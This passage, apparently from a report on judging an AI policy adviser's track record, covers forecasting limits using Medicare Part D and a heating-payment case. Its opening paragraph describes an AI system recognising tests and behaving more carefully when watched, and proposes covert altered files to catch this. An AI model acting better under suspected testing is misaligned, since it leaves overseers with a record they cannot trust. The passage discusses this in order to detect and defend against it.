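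Games and invented populations are simpler than real cases, so an adviser that finds every duplicated record in a test may still base a real take-up rate on the wrong schemes. It may also recognise the test, because invented data are often too tidy and famous old cases are easy to identify. If a system behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its record will be better than its ordinary work deserves. Output tests can't rule this out, as Seth and Sankarapu argue about hidden aims. Staff can make a test harder to recognise by altering one figure in real files and sending them with ordinary work, as long as someone keeps a list of the altered files and withdraws the results before an official acts on them.

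### From short questions to large ones

There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over to longer periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, though everyone got worse as the period lengthened. But 300 days is much shorter than the four years it took to revise the Part D estimate.

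A good record on short questions supports trust in a large recommendation when the large question consists mostly of short ones. If the adviser has accurately predicted monthly claims for many schemes that require a form, its 90% figure for the heating payment deserves more weight than a first attempt would. Reviewers should still check that those schemes were new and that the department hasn't changed the model since.

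A record of accurate forecasts is much weaker evidence when a reform creates conditions that have no precedent. Before 2022, several political camps had proposed versions of the Medicare Part D redesign. According to CRFB, estimators put all of them between $50 billion in savings and $30 billion in costs over ten years. They seem to have underestimated how much patients' own payments had been holding down drug use. Accurate forecasts under the old rules would not have exposed that mistake.

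Errors also grow when a recommendation depends on a small difference between large numbers. CRFB gives the example of a policy with $500 billion of costs and $490 billion of savings. If the costs turn out 2% higher, the net cost doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. An adviser whose estimates are usually within 2% could have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about whether that policy is affordable.

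Tournament questions also don't usually depend on how people respond to the forecast. In the heating case, energy companies that now give poor customers discounts might withdraw them once the government pays £300. An adviser with thousands of correct predictions about energy prices would have no record of predicting such reactions.
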